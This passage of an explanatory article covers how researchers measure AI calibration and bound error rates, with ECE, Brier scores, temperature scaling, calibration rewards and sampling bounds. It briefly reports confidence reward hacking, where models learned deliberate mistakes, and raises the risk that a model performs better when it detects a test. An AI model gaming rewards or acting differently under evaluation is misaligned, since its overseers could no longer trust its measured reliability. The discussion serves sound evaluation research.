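In the three subjects with citations, failure rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. In programming, the failure rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

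Fan and colleagues ran a separate test of 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and some about invented ones. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, probably because obscure real items leave some trace in the training data, which makes a model more likely to guess, while invented items leave none. Tests that use made-up names may therefore overstate how well models admit ignorance.

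### Facts that models almost never get wrong

Models rarely get country capitals wrong, but Kalai and colleagues give no measured error rate for capitals or for other often-repeated facts, such as Einstein's birthday.

Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI result that is close to the figure we need. On LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics, about 1% of the claims by GPT-5 models were hallucinated, even without web search. This is good evidence that models can write about familiar subjects with few errors. But a model selects which facts to include in a long answer and can leave out a date it is unsure of, so the error rate may be higher when a user asks for that date specifically.

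The way developers maintain fact tests makes it harder to find classes of facts that models recall reliably. When Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, it removed some of the best candidates for such a class. Those questions can't simply serve as evidence now, because they would be chosen for their results, like the ten tests on which o1 made no errors. A tester would have to define the class first and then ask new questions from it.

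"Capitals of countries" is a much better class to test than "facts repeated often in training". Users can tell from a question whether it asks for a capital, but they can't tell whether a fact was repeated often, because they can't see the training data. There are also only about 200 capitals, so a tester could ask for every one in several wordings.

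## Experiments on calibration

To find out whether a model overestimates its chance of being right, researchers ask it to give that chance as a number and compare the number with how often its answers are right. Tests that penalise errors can't show whether overestimation is the reason a model guesses too often.

### Two scores for confidence

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. For each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. They then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

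ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 60 are right. Accuracy differs from confidence by 0.1 in the first bin and by 0 in the second. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is computed without bins. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence in an answer and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.9, (c − z)² is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The 200 answers above have a Brier score of 0.205.

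Suppose the model attaches 0.7 to every answer instead. Since 140 of the 200 answers are right, its ECE is zero. Any system can achieve perfect calibration by attaching its average success rate to every answer, but the number is then useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Before the change, a user who kept only the answers at 0.9 would have had 80% of them right instead of 70%.

The Brier score gets slightly worse, rising to 0.21, because it measures refinement as well as calibration. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes this standard division. In the original example, miscalibration contributes 0.005 and the remaining 0.200 depends on how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. For the constant 0.7, the two parts are zero and 0.21. Many papers also report the AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than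 a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.62 for the original example and 0.5, no better than chance, for the constant.

### Bins and small samples

The ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a model is right on 99 of 100 answers given with confidence 0.91, and on 91 of 100 answers given with confidence 0.99. Its confidence is off by 0.08 in each group, and it is more confident in the group where it is less accurate. But if both groups fall in one bin from 0.9 to 1, the average confidence and the share of right answers are both 0.95, and the ECE is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of such opposite errors within a bin.

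Narrower bins make this less likely, but they hold fewer answers, so chance alone can create gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 0.9, the share it gets right will differ from 0.9 by 0.07 on average. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is 0.008. The ECE ignores the sign of these gaps, so they can't cancel out, and it tends to overestimate miscalibration. It can also underestimate miscalibration, as *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) showed with simulated data for which the true error was known. In those simulations, the best number of bins grew with sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for a squared version of the measure, the bias fades in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

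Modern models make the problem worse because most of their answers fall into the top few bins, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains. One remedy is to choose bins that each hold the same number of answers. Berta and colleagues avoid bins by training a correction on some of the answers and measuring how much it improves the confidence scores on the rest. A poor correction misses some of the miscalibration, so their estimate of it is too low on average.

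For elementary outputs, the highest confidence levels matter most, and the ECE is least informative there. Being right 99% of the time instead of 99.9% means ten errors in 1,000 answers instead of one, but confusing the two adds at most 0.009 to the ECE. A hundred answers are too few to tell which rate is correct, since a system that is right 99% of the time makes no errors in 37% of such samples, but a thousand are usually enough. Showing that the rate is at least 99.9% takes about 3,000 answers without an error, ten times as many as the 300 photographs for 99% in the first section. The model must have given 99.9% confidence to every one of these answers, so if it does that for one answer in five, the test needs about 15,000 questions.

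*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that an accurate model can also get a low ECE by being equally confident in every answer. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts in Humanity's First Exam. If it had given every answer 99% confidence, its ECE would have been only 0.012, but the confidence scores would not have helped anyone tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

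### Token probabilities, stated numbers and agreement

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and researchers can read its confidence from these numbers. This works best when each answer is a single token, because in free text the probability of one answer is split among its wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) labelled the options of multiple-choice questions with letters and compared the probabilities of the letters.

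When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer token may not reflect its uncertainty. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, however doubtful the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they tried to compare token probabilities with the numerical confidence that models stated. For the three models that allowed the comparison, the stated confidence was usually a little better calibrated.

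Stated numbers are easy to get, since a user only has to ask, but they are coarse. In the same study, 91% of the numbers from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%. A model that chooses between 95% and 100% cannot express the difference between 99% and 99.9%.

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. If seven of ten attempts give 1847, the confidence in 1847 is 0.7. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with three others on seven sets of science and maths questions. The full benchmark contains 685,000 responses from up to 20 models. Only agreement was well calibrated. The stated confidence of models trained to follow instructions did not correlate with accuracy, although that of OpenAI's gpt-oss models did somewhat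 better on difficult questions. Michael and colleagues found a clear relationship between stated confidence and accuracy, so whether the two are related seems to depend on the models and on how researchers ask.

Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers takes several times as much computing, and it works only if a model's mistakes vary. It would give the steady counter from the first section 100% confidence on every count, including the wrong ones. The strongest models on Humanity's First Exam also mostly repeat their mistakes, so agreement is less promising for the systems that people are most likely to build on.

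### From image classifiers to language models

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) found that this was no longer true. It tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. An old five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate but overconfident, with an ECE of 16.53%.

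They attribute this to the training loss, which penalises low probabilities for right answers. Once a large network classifies nearly every training picture correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network kept doing this while its probabilities for new pictures got worse, even though its error rate on those pictures fell from 29% to 27%.

Temperature scaling is a simple remedy. Before a classifier produces probabilities, it gives each category a score. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, which researchers choose using labelled examples kept out of training. For example, if the only categories are "cat" and "dog", and they score 4 and 1, the usual formula gives "cat" a probability of 95%. With a temperature of 2, the scores become 2 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 82%. The classifier still answers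 "cat", so its accuracy doesn't change. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities of three early language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were also clearly not well calibrated on factual questions. Kadavath and colleagues then found that Anthropic's larger pretrained models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and that calibration improved with size. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

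They also had models judge their own free-text answers. After a model proposed an answer, they showed it the answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, these estimates were poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. The estimates improved when the prompt included 20 worked examples or several of the model's other attempts at the same question.

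Another experiment trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, its predictions for new trivia questions were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. On a test of supplying the last word of a passage, the AUROC was only 0.61 and the predictions were uniformly too low. Training on more kinds of task, including this one, raised the AUROC on this test to 0.85.

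### What post-training changes

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which often makes calibration worse. Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at models trained with human feedback, a method that favours the answers people rate highly. These models' token probabilities appeared very miscalibrated, but using the same temperature of 2.5 on three different tests largely corrected them. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes systematic overconfidence as a common result of post-training.

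Temperature scaling cannot always repair the miscalibration of instruction-tuned models. Müller and colleagues found that many of these models put nearly all the probability on one option for almost every question. Models that reason before answering differed by developer. The gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options and their probabilities remained more useful. The researchers had no access to the developers' training methods, so they could only guess at the cause.

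A common way to train reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with accuracy scores, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from this reward:

reward = z − (c − z)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p². This grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The questions required facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed so that the model would sometimes lack the information. The last column is an average over six other tests.

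| Training | Right, trained task | ECE, trained task | AUROC, trained task | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The middle row matches what we'd expect from a model that always states 100% confidence. The trained model got 37% of the answers wrong, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. On the trained task, its ECE was still lower than before training, but only because it answered more questions correctly. On the other tests, where accuracy barely changed, its ECE rose.

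The Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated miscalibration on the trained task. On other tasks, its ECE of 0.21 was the lowest of the methods compared, but still far too high to treat the model's confidence scores as probabilities of being correct.

With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They proved that adding a reward for right answers removes the incentive as long as the Brier penalty is no larger than in Damani and colleagues' formula. If the penalty is doubled, any honest answer with less than a 50% chance of being right scores lower on average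 than a deliberate mistake. In their experiments, models trained with rewards that favoured deliberate mistakes sometimes learned to make them.

Tan and colleagues also connected these rewards to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests. If a quiz is scored under a whole range of penalties, and the model answers only when its stated confidence is high enough for each penalty, the average score is a reward that can't be hacked in this way. Other recent work changes what the reward covers. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

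### Hard questions, easy questions and LifeEval

Michael and colleagues made the most careful recent measurement of stated confidence, testing 11 models released between 2024 and mid-2025. They preregistered their analysis plan and listed their departures from it. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct.

This nine-point gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. The table gives averages over the 11 models, calculated from the published results for four of the six question sets.

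| Questions | Right | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |

The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. It can arise without a general bias toward overconfidence. If confidence only roughly tracks accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does from one task to another, so it ends up too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. The same 11 models could have appeared underconfident overall on a test with more reading questions and fewer puzzles.

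The difficulty of a question depends on the model. GPT-4o solved 36% of the logic puzzles and stated 86% confidence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97% and stated 98%. The puzzle results are the weakest evidence, because the researchers kept only questions for which every model gave a readable answer, which left 86 of the 230 puzzles.

Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a test in which only difficulty varies. Given an American's sex and current age, the model guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin makes the task easier.

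The true probability is known, because the US Social Security Administration publishes the chance of dying at each age. For a guess of k years and a margin of r, it is

p = sum of S(i) × q(i) for every age i from k − r to k + r

where S(i) is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance of dying at age i after reaching it. An ordinary question shows only whether an answer is right, so researchers need many answers to find out whether 35% was a sensible confidence. LifeEval gives the correct confidence for each single guess.

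With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. Claude Haiku 3 was an extreme case, since its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better than the other six. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others, and their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150.

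Memory explains part of this. The life tables are public, and an AI judge found strong signs of their exact values in more than 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found them in only one of 751 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model, which still had a low ECE of 0.040. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers removed all answers with any sign of these values.

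LifeEval is narrow, and its questions have no single right answer that a model could know. Its main lesson for a mug counter or a sign reader is that a confidence of 90% probably understates the reliability of easy readings and overstates that of hard ones.

### Comparing models that differ in accuracy

A model that always states 100% has an ECE equal to its error rate. If one such model is right on 90% of questions and another on 60%, their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.4, although they express confidence in the same way. In a milder case, Guo and colleagues' network for reading house numbers had an ECE of only 0.44%, but its error rate was also only 1.98%. They noted that the ratio of ECE to error rate was similar on other tasks.

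Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that this makes most comparisons between models unfair. They propose accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), which compares two models in three ways. The first uses only questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second keeps all the answers but changes their weights. To compare a model with 90% accuracy to one with 60%, it weights each of the better model's right answers by 0.6/0.9 and each wrong one by 0.4/0.1, so that right answers make up 60% of the total weight. The third has both models judge the same pool of proposed answers.

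They applied these comparisons to large and small versions of several open models, and to models with and without extended reasoning. In 72% of the 120 cases, at least one of the three comparisons reversed the ranking given by ordinary ECE. Some of the calibration advantage that earlier studies attributed to model size and reasoning may therefore be an effect of accuracy. Accuracy could also explain some of the calibration advantage that Rabanser and colleagues found in newer models, which were no better at discrimination, if those models were also right more often.

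*The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) reports that the least competent of four models, Kimi K2, was the most overconfident, like people who know too little to notice their own mistakes. This comparison is misleading because Kimi K2's stated confidence averaged 95.7%, lower than the 99.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the four. Kimi K2's overconfidence came entirely from its low accuracy. Even that accuracy is doubtful, because it scored 6.6% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%, which suggests a fault in the marking.

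Yang and colleagues' correction has a serious drawback of its own, because it can penalize a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the better model states 0.9 for every answer and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. The reweighting lowers its measured accuracy to 60% but leaves its confidence at 0.9, which raises its ECE to 0.3. A weaker model that states 0.7 and is right 60% of the time keeps its ECE of 0.1 and ranks higher. A reversed ranking therefore doesn't show that the original one was wrong. Someone deciding whether to believe a stated 90% needs the system's ordinary calibration on the questions they intend to ask.

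LifeEval largely avoids this dispute because its reasoning models averaged 54.2% accuracy and its other models 52.8%. These accuracies are so close that the large gap in ECE must come from the models' confidence.

### Calibration within groups

The invented mug counter in the section on philosophical arguments was right on 900 of 1,000 photographs. If it outputs 90% confidence for every count, it is perfectly calibrated. But it was right on 95% of the photographs with nothing hidden and only 70% of those with some objects partly hidden, so its confidence would be 20 percentage points too high for a shop with crowded shelves.

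Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stronger requirement, multicalibration, in 2018. Developers list many groups of inputs, such as photographs with hidden objects, photographs in dim light and photographs from a particular store. In every group, and at every confidence level, the share of correct answers must be close to the stated confidence. The groups can overlap, so a dim photograph with hidden objects belongs to both of those groups.

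To achieve this, a program finds a group and a confidence level where confidence doesn't match accuracy, shifts the confidence of those answers by the average error, and repeats. Each correction lowers the Brier score. For instance, changing 90% to 70% on the 200 photographs with hidden objects lowers it from 0.090 to 0.082. A later correction can reintroduce error into a group that was already corrected, but the process must end because the score can't fall below zero, which limits the number of corrections of any given size.

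Multicalibration rules out always stating the average success rate, unless that rate is the same in every group. It also makes the generality problem, the question of which class of cases should determine an output's error rate, less serious. The shop no longer has to choose between "dim photographs" and "photographs with hidden objects", because the same confidence is right on average for both. With a rich enough collection of groups, the confidence approaches the best possible prediction from the input. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) discusses the conditions for this and studies what happens when developers add groups suited to a particular application.

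Questions for language models can be grouped by subject. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) compared nine models and found that calibration remained poor on questions about people. Showing the models several possible answers reduced ECE by up to 90%, but it also made them far more accurate, which lowers ECE by itself. Questions can also be grouped by language, and *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) examines calibration and abstention in African languages.

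The protection covers only the listed groups. The program must also be able to recognise each group from the input, which rules out a group such as "photographs that the counter gets wrong". Each combination of group and confidence level needs enough labelled answers to reveal an error, so the problem of small samples recurs for each one.

### High error rates with perfect calibration

A system that guesses strangers' birthdays with a confidence of 1/365 in each guess is perfectly calibrated but almost always wrong. Improving calibration makes the stated confidences more accurate but doesn't correct wrong answers. Temperature scaling is the clearest example, because it changes the confidences and leaves the answers the same. If a shop has 100 counts, each with a calibrated confidence of 90%, it should expect about ten to be wrong, but it can't tell from the confidences which ones they are.

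Calibration is also an average over a distribution of questions, and a model can lose it when the questions change. Damani and colleagues trained a model whose ECE rose from 0.03 on familiar tasks to 0.21 on unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling has the same limit, since Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to choose the temperature come from the same distribution as the system's later inputs.

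Even on familiar questions, good average calibration can hide poor calibration at the confidence levels that matter most. Suppose a shop orders automatically whenever the counter's confidence is 99% or more, which is the case for 50 of 1,000 counts. If five of those 50 are wrong, the error rate on automatic orders is ten times what the confidence implies, but this gap adds only 0.0045 to the ECE. A guarantee for such a threshold must be based on testing the answers that meet it.

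## Bounding the error rate of a class by sampling

The simplest certificate, like the test of 300 photographs in the first section, uses only the number of errors the system makes on a random sample of cases. A formula converts the number of errors in a sample of any size into an upper bound on the error rate. The tester doesn't need to see inside the system, so the same method works for a mug counter, a sign reader and a language model that answers questions about capitals.

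### From a count of errors to a bound

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard calculation in 1934. For k errors in n cases, the upper bound at 95% confidence is the error rate p that solves

sum of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) for every i from 0 to k = 0.05

The left side is the probability of making k errors or fewer when the true error rate is p. It falls as p rises, so a system with an error rate above the bound would make k errors or fewer less than 5% of the time.

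If the system makes no errors, only the first term remains:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon who has done 100 operations with no deaths can rule out only a death rate above 3%.

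The last column of the table assumes that a person needs ten seconds to count the mugs in each photograph.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors | Time to count by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 50 minutes |
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 83 hours |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 950 years without a break |

A test that allows no errors needs few cases, but it fails many good systems. A counter with an error rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, still makes at least one error in 300 cases about 26% of the time. A longer test can allow some errors and still support a bound of 1%. It can allow one error in 473 cases, two in 628, or three in 773. The same counter would fail the 773-case test less than 1% of the time.

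The tester has to choose the test in advance. Someone who plans 299 cases, finds one error and then extends the test to 473 has given the counter two chances to pass. A counter with an error rate of exactly 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Other formulas can require far more cases to reach the same bound. Zhang and Kang's *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios* includes a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any score between 0 and 1. For 300 cases without an error, it gives an upper bound of 7.8% on the error rate instead of 1%, and reaching 1% takes about 18,400 error-free cases.

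### Testing for one error in a billion

Aircraft makers faced the problem in the last row of the table decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

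Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement is a possible shortcut, but it has diminishing returns, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In data from a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up first, so later repairs take longer to find and improve the program less.

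Another approach is to combine several moderately reliable programs, so that the system fails only if two of them fail together. If the programs fail independently, the combination can be extremely reliable. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers would have to measure joint failures to know whether the failures are independent. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

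Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. A system that receives one input a day, but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. They set such systems aside because flight controls can't be tested this quickly, but many elementary outputs can. A thousand computers, each taking a tenth of a second per photograph, could count the mugs in three billion photographs in three and a half days, but counting them by hand to check the results would take 950 years.

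Looking back at their paper in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini describe the same change. Cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so the doubts now concern the test equipment and the answer key. They also object to being credited with a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

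A practical solution is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which no one may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection.

### Evidence from before the test

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate, and then updates the prior on the test results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) applies this to a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. With a prior that averages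 0.15% and gives a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, the bound falls to 0.11%.

Much of this improvement came from the prior. To fit those two figures, the chosen type of curve has to assign a 50% probability, before any patient is observed, to a risk below about one in 700 million, and nobody had evidence for that. Priors meant to express ignorance don't settle the bound either, because the usual ones give values from almost zero to 1.8%.

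Littlewood and Strigini, who also prefer Bayesian methods, show that a test adds little evidence when the required reliability is very high. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a program's reliability and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An observer who gives it even odds of running for a million hours after that test must essentially have believed it was that reliable beforehand.

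The Bayesian approach has a clear advantage when later steps use the error rate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. Using their best estimate of the false alarm rate, one in 14,000, Winkler and colleagues calculated a 5.3% chance that she had the disorder. Using the rule of three's upper bound instead gave a chance below 2%, so a bound meant to be cautious produced a lower estimate of the danger to the child.

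Doubt about the bound also raises the worst-case probability that the next output is wrong. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a counter's error rate is at most 1%. In the worst case, the counter is always wrong if the expert is mistaken, so the probability that the next count is wrong is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or almost 6%. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues for treating this kind of confidence formally.

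Evidence about a system's design can support a strong prior, but Littlewood and Strigini find this evidence weaker than engineers hope. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer who started from ignorance should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. A proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining these kinds of evidence with tests helps, but Littlewood and Strigini don't expect the combination to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

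In 2011 they added that good engineering practice is mainly evidence that a program has no faults, rather than that it has a particular failure rate. Such evidence is useful for a nuclear protection program of a few lines, which might have no faults, but much less useful for a learned counter, since even the best model on Humanity's First Exam made errors in every broad type of task.

### What the bound takes for granted

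The calculation is exact, but it describes the counter in the shop only if several assumptions hold.

The test cases must represent the class in the proportions users will meet. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. A tester who can't predict the mix could certify each condition separately. For ten conditions, such as dim light or shiny shelves, 299 cases each would support a bound of 1% on any one of them. But with ten tests, a bad counter has ten chances to pass one by chance. Keeping the total risk of a false pass at 5% takes 528 cases per condition, or 5,280 in all.

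The cases must also be independent. Suppose the 300 photographs show 30 shelves, ten times each, and the counter gets either all ten photographs of a shelf right or all ten wrong. The test then has only 30 independent cases, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Errors can be concentrated on certain kinds of photograph without invalidating the bound, as long as the tester draws each photograph independently from the whole class.

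The model must also stay the same. If the counter miscounts one of 300 photographs and its developers retrain it on that photograph, a perfect score on the same 300 proves very little. Those photographs are no longer a random sample of what the new counter will see, because the developers chose the change to fit them. Retraining could also have created errors elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence.

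Finally, the system must behave in tests as it does in use. Employees who know they are being tested may hold the tablet more carefully. The system itself can also respond to signs of a test. Volkswagen was found in 2015 to have sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. A language model might answer exam-like questions more accurately than casual ones, even if nobody intended this. A larger test doesn't help if every question shows the same sign of being a test. Drawing cases from ordinary use, without announcing it, avoids the problem.

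### An answer key with 1% errors

The bound also assumes a correct answer key, which is doubtful because researchers have found errors in published benchmarks. If the key is wrong on 1% of photographs, even a perfect counter would usually fail a test of 300 cases that allows no errors, unless the tester checked every disagreement by hand.

The more serious problem is agreement between a wrong count and a wrong key. Every wrong count either disagrees with the key or matches a wrong entry in it, so

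error rate ≤ rate of disagreement + error rate of the key

If the counter matches the key on all 30,000 photographs, the first term is at most 0.01% but the second is still 1%, so the bound is 1.01%. Using three billion photographs would lower it only to 1.00%.

The true error rate would be far lower if the key's errors were independent of the counter's. But a person looking at the photograph can miss a mug hidden behind a milk jug as easily as the counter can. To get a tighter bound, the tester has to recheck some of the agreements by a better method, such as taking the mugs out of the cupboard. If 3,000 randomly chosen agreements contain no shared error, the rate of shared errors is at most 0.1%. Testing the counter directly against the better method would have taken just as many careful checks.

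### Grading by an imperfect AI judge

Marking by people is slow and expensive, so many testers use a language model as the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for the judge's mistakes. People first mark a small set of answers, and the judge marks the same set. Comparing the two sets of marks gives estimates of t, the share of wrong answers that the judge flags as wrong, and f, the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then marks a much larger set alone.

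If the system's true error rate is e, the judge should flag a share of

f + (t − f) × e

To test whether the error rate is below some limit a, the tester puts a in place of e and gets T, the share that the judge would flag at exactly that limit. The estimates of t and f are uncertain, so the system passes only if the judge flags less than

T − 1.645 × √( T(1 − T)/n + a² × t(1 − t)/w + (1 − a)² × f(1 − f)/r )

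Here n is the number of answers that only the judge marked, and w and r are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the set that people marked. The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence.

Suppose people mark 400 answers and find 20 wrong and 380 right. The judge flags 18 of the wrong ones and 19 of the right ones, so t is 90% and f is 5%. For a limit of 10%, T is 13.5%. If the judge then marks 10,000 more answers, the system passes when the judge flags less than 11.4% of them. That flag rate corresponds to a true error rate of about 7.6%.

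By the same kind of approximation, a tester who used only the 400 human-marked answers would pass the system at an observed error rate of up to 7.5%. The 10,000 extra answers therefore add almost nothing, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of f. If the judge flagged only 1% of right answers, the system could pass with a true error rate of up to about 8.4%. Feng and colleagues prove a general condition for when the judge is worth using, which judges with a high t and a low f are more likely to meet.

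They tested the method on classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech, and on a language model's responses in a safety dataset. The method kept the rate of false passes at about 5%, and with good judges it passed considerably more of the acceptable systems than direct testing did. Another technique, prediction-powered inference, usually passed even more of them but reveals less about the judge's mistakes.

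For very reliable systems, the correction is much less attractive. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags a fraction f = 1% of right answers. A perfect system would have 1% of its answers flagged, and one at the limit would have 1.09% flagged. To tell them apart, the tester needs such a precise estimate of f that people would have to mark more than 30,000 right answers, while direct testing needs about 3,000 answers without an error. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and that their method assumes the human marks are correct.

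### One prompt or the whole class

Repeating one question many times takes much less work than writing and marking new ones. Some recent certificates use this repetition to show that a model favours a particular answer. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) describes a test that works like a series of bets. The most common answer in ten attempts at a question becomes the candidate. The tester then starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of it on each new attempt matching the candidate. If the model gives that answer at most half the time, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Reaching 20 therefore certifies that the model gives the candidate answer more than half the time. The tester can stop at any time, so extending the test after an error doesn't invalidate it.

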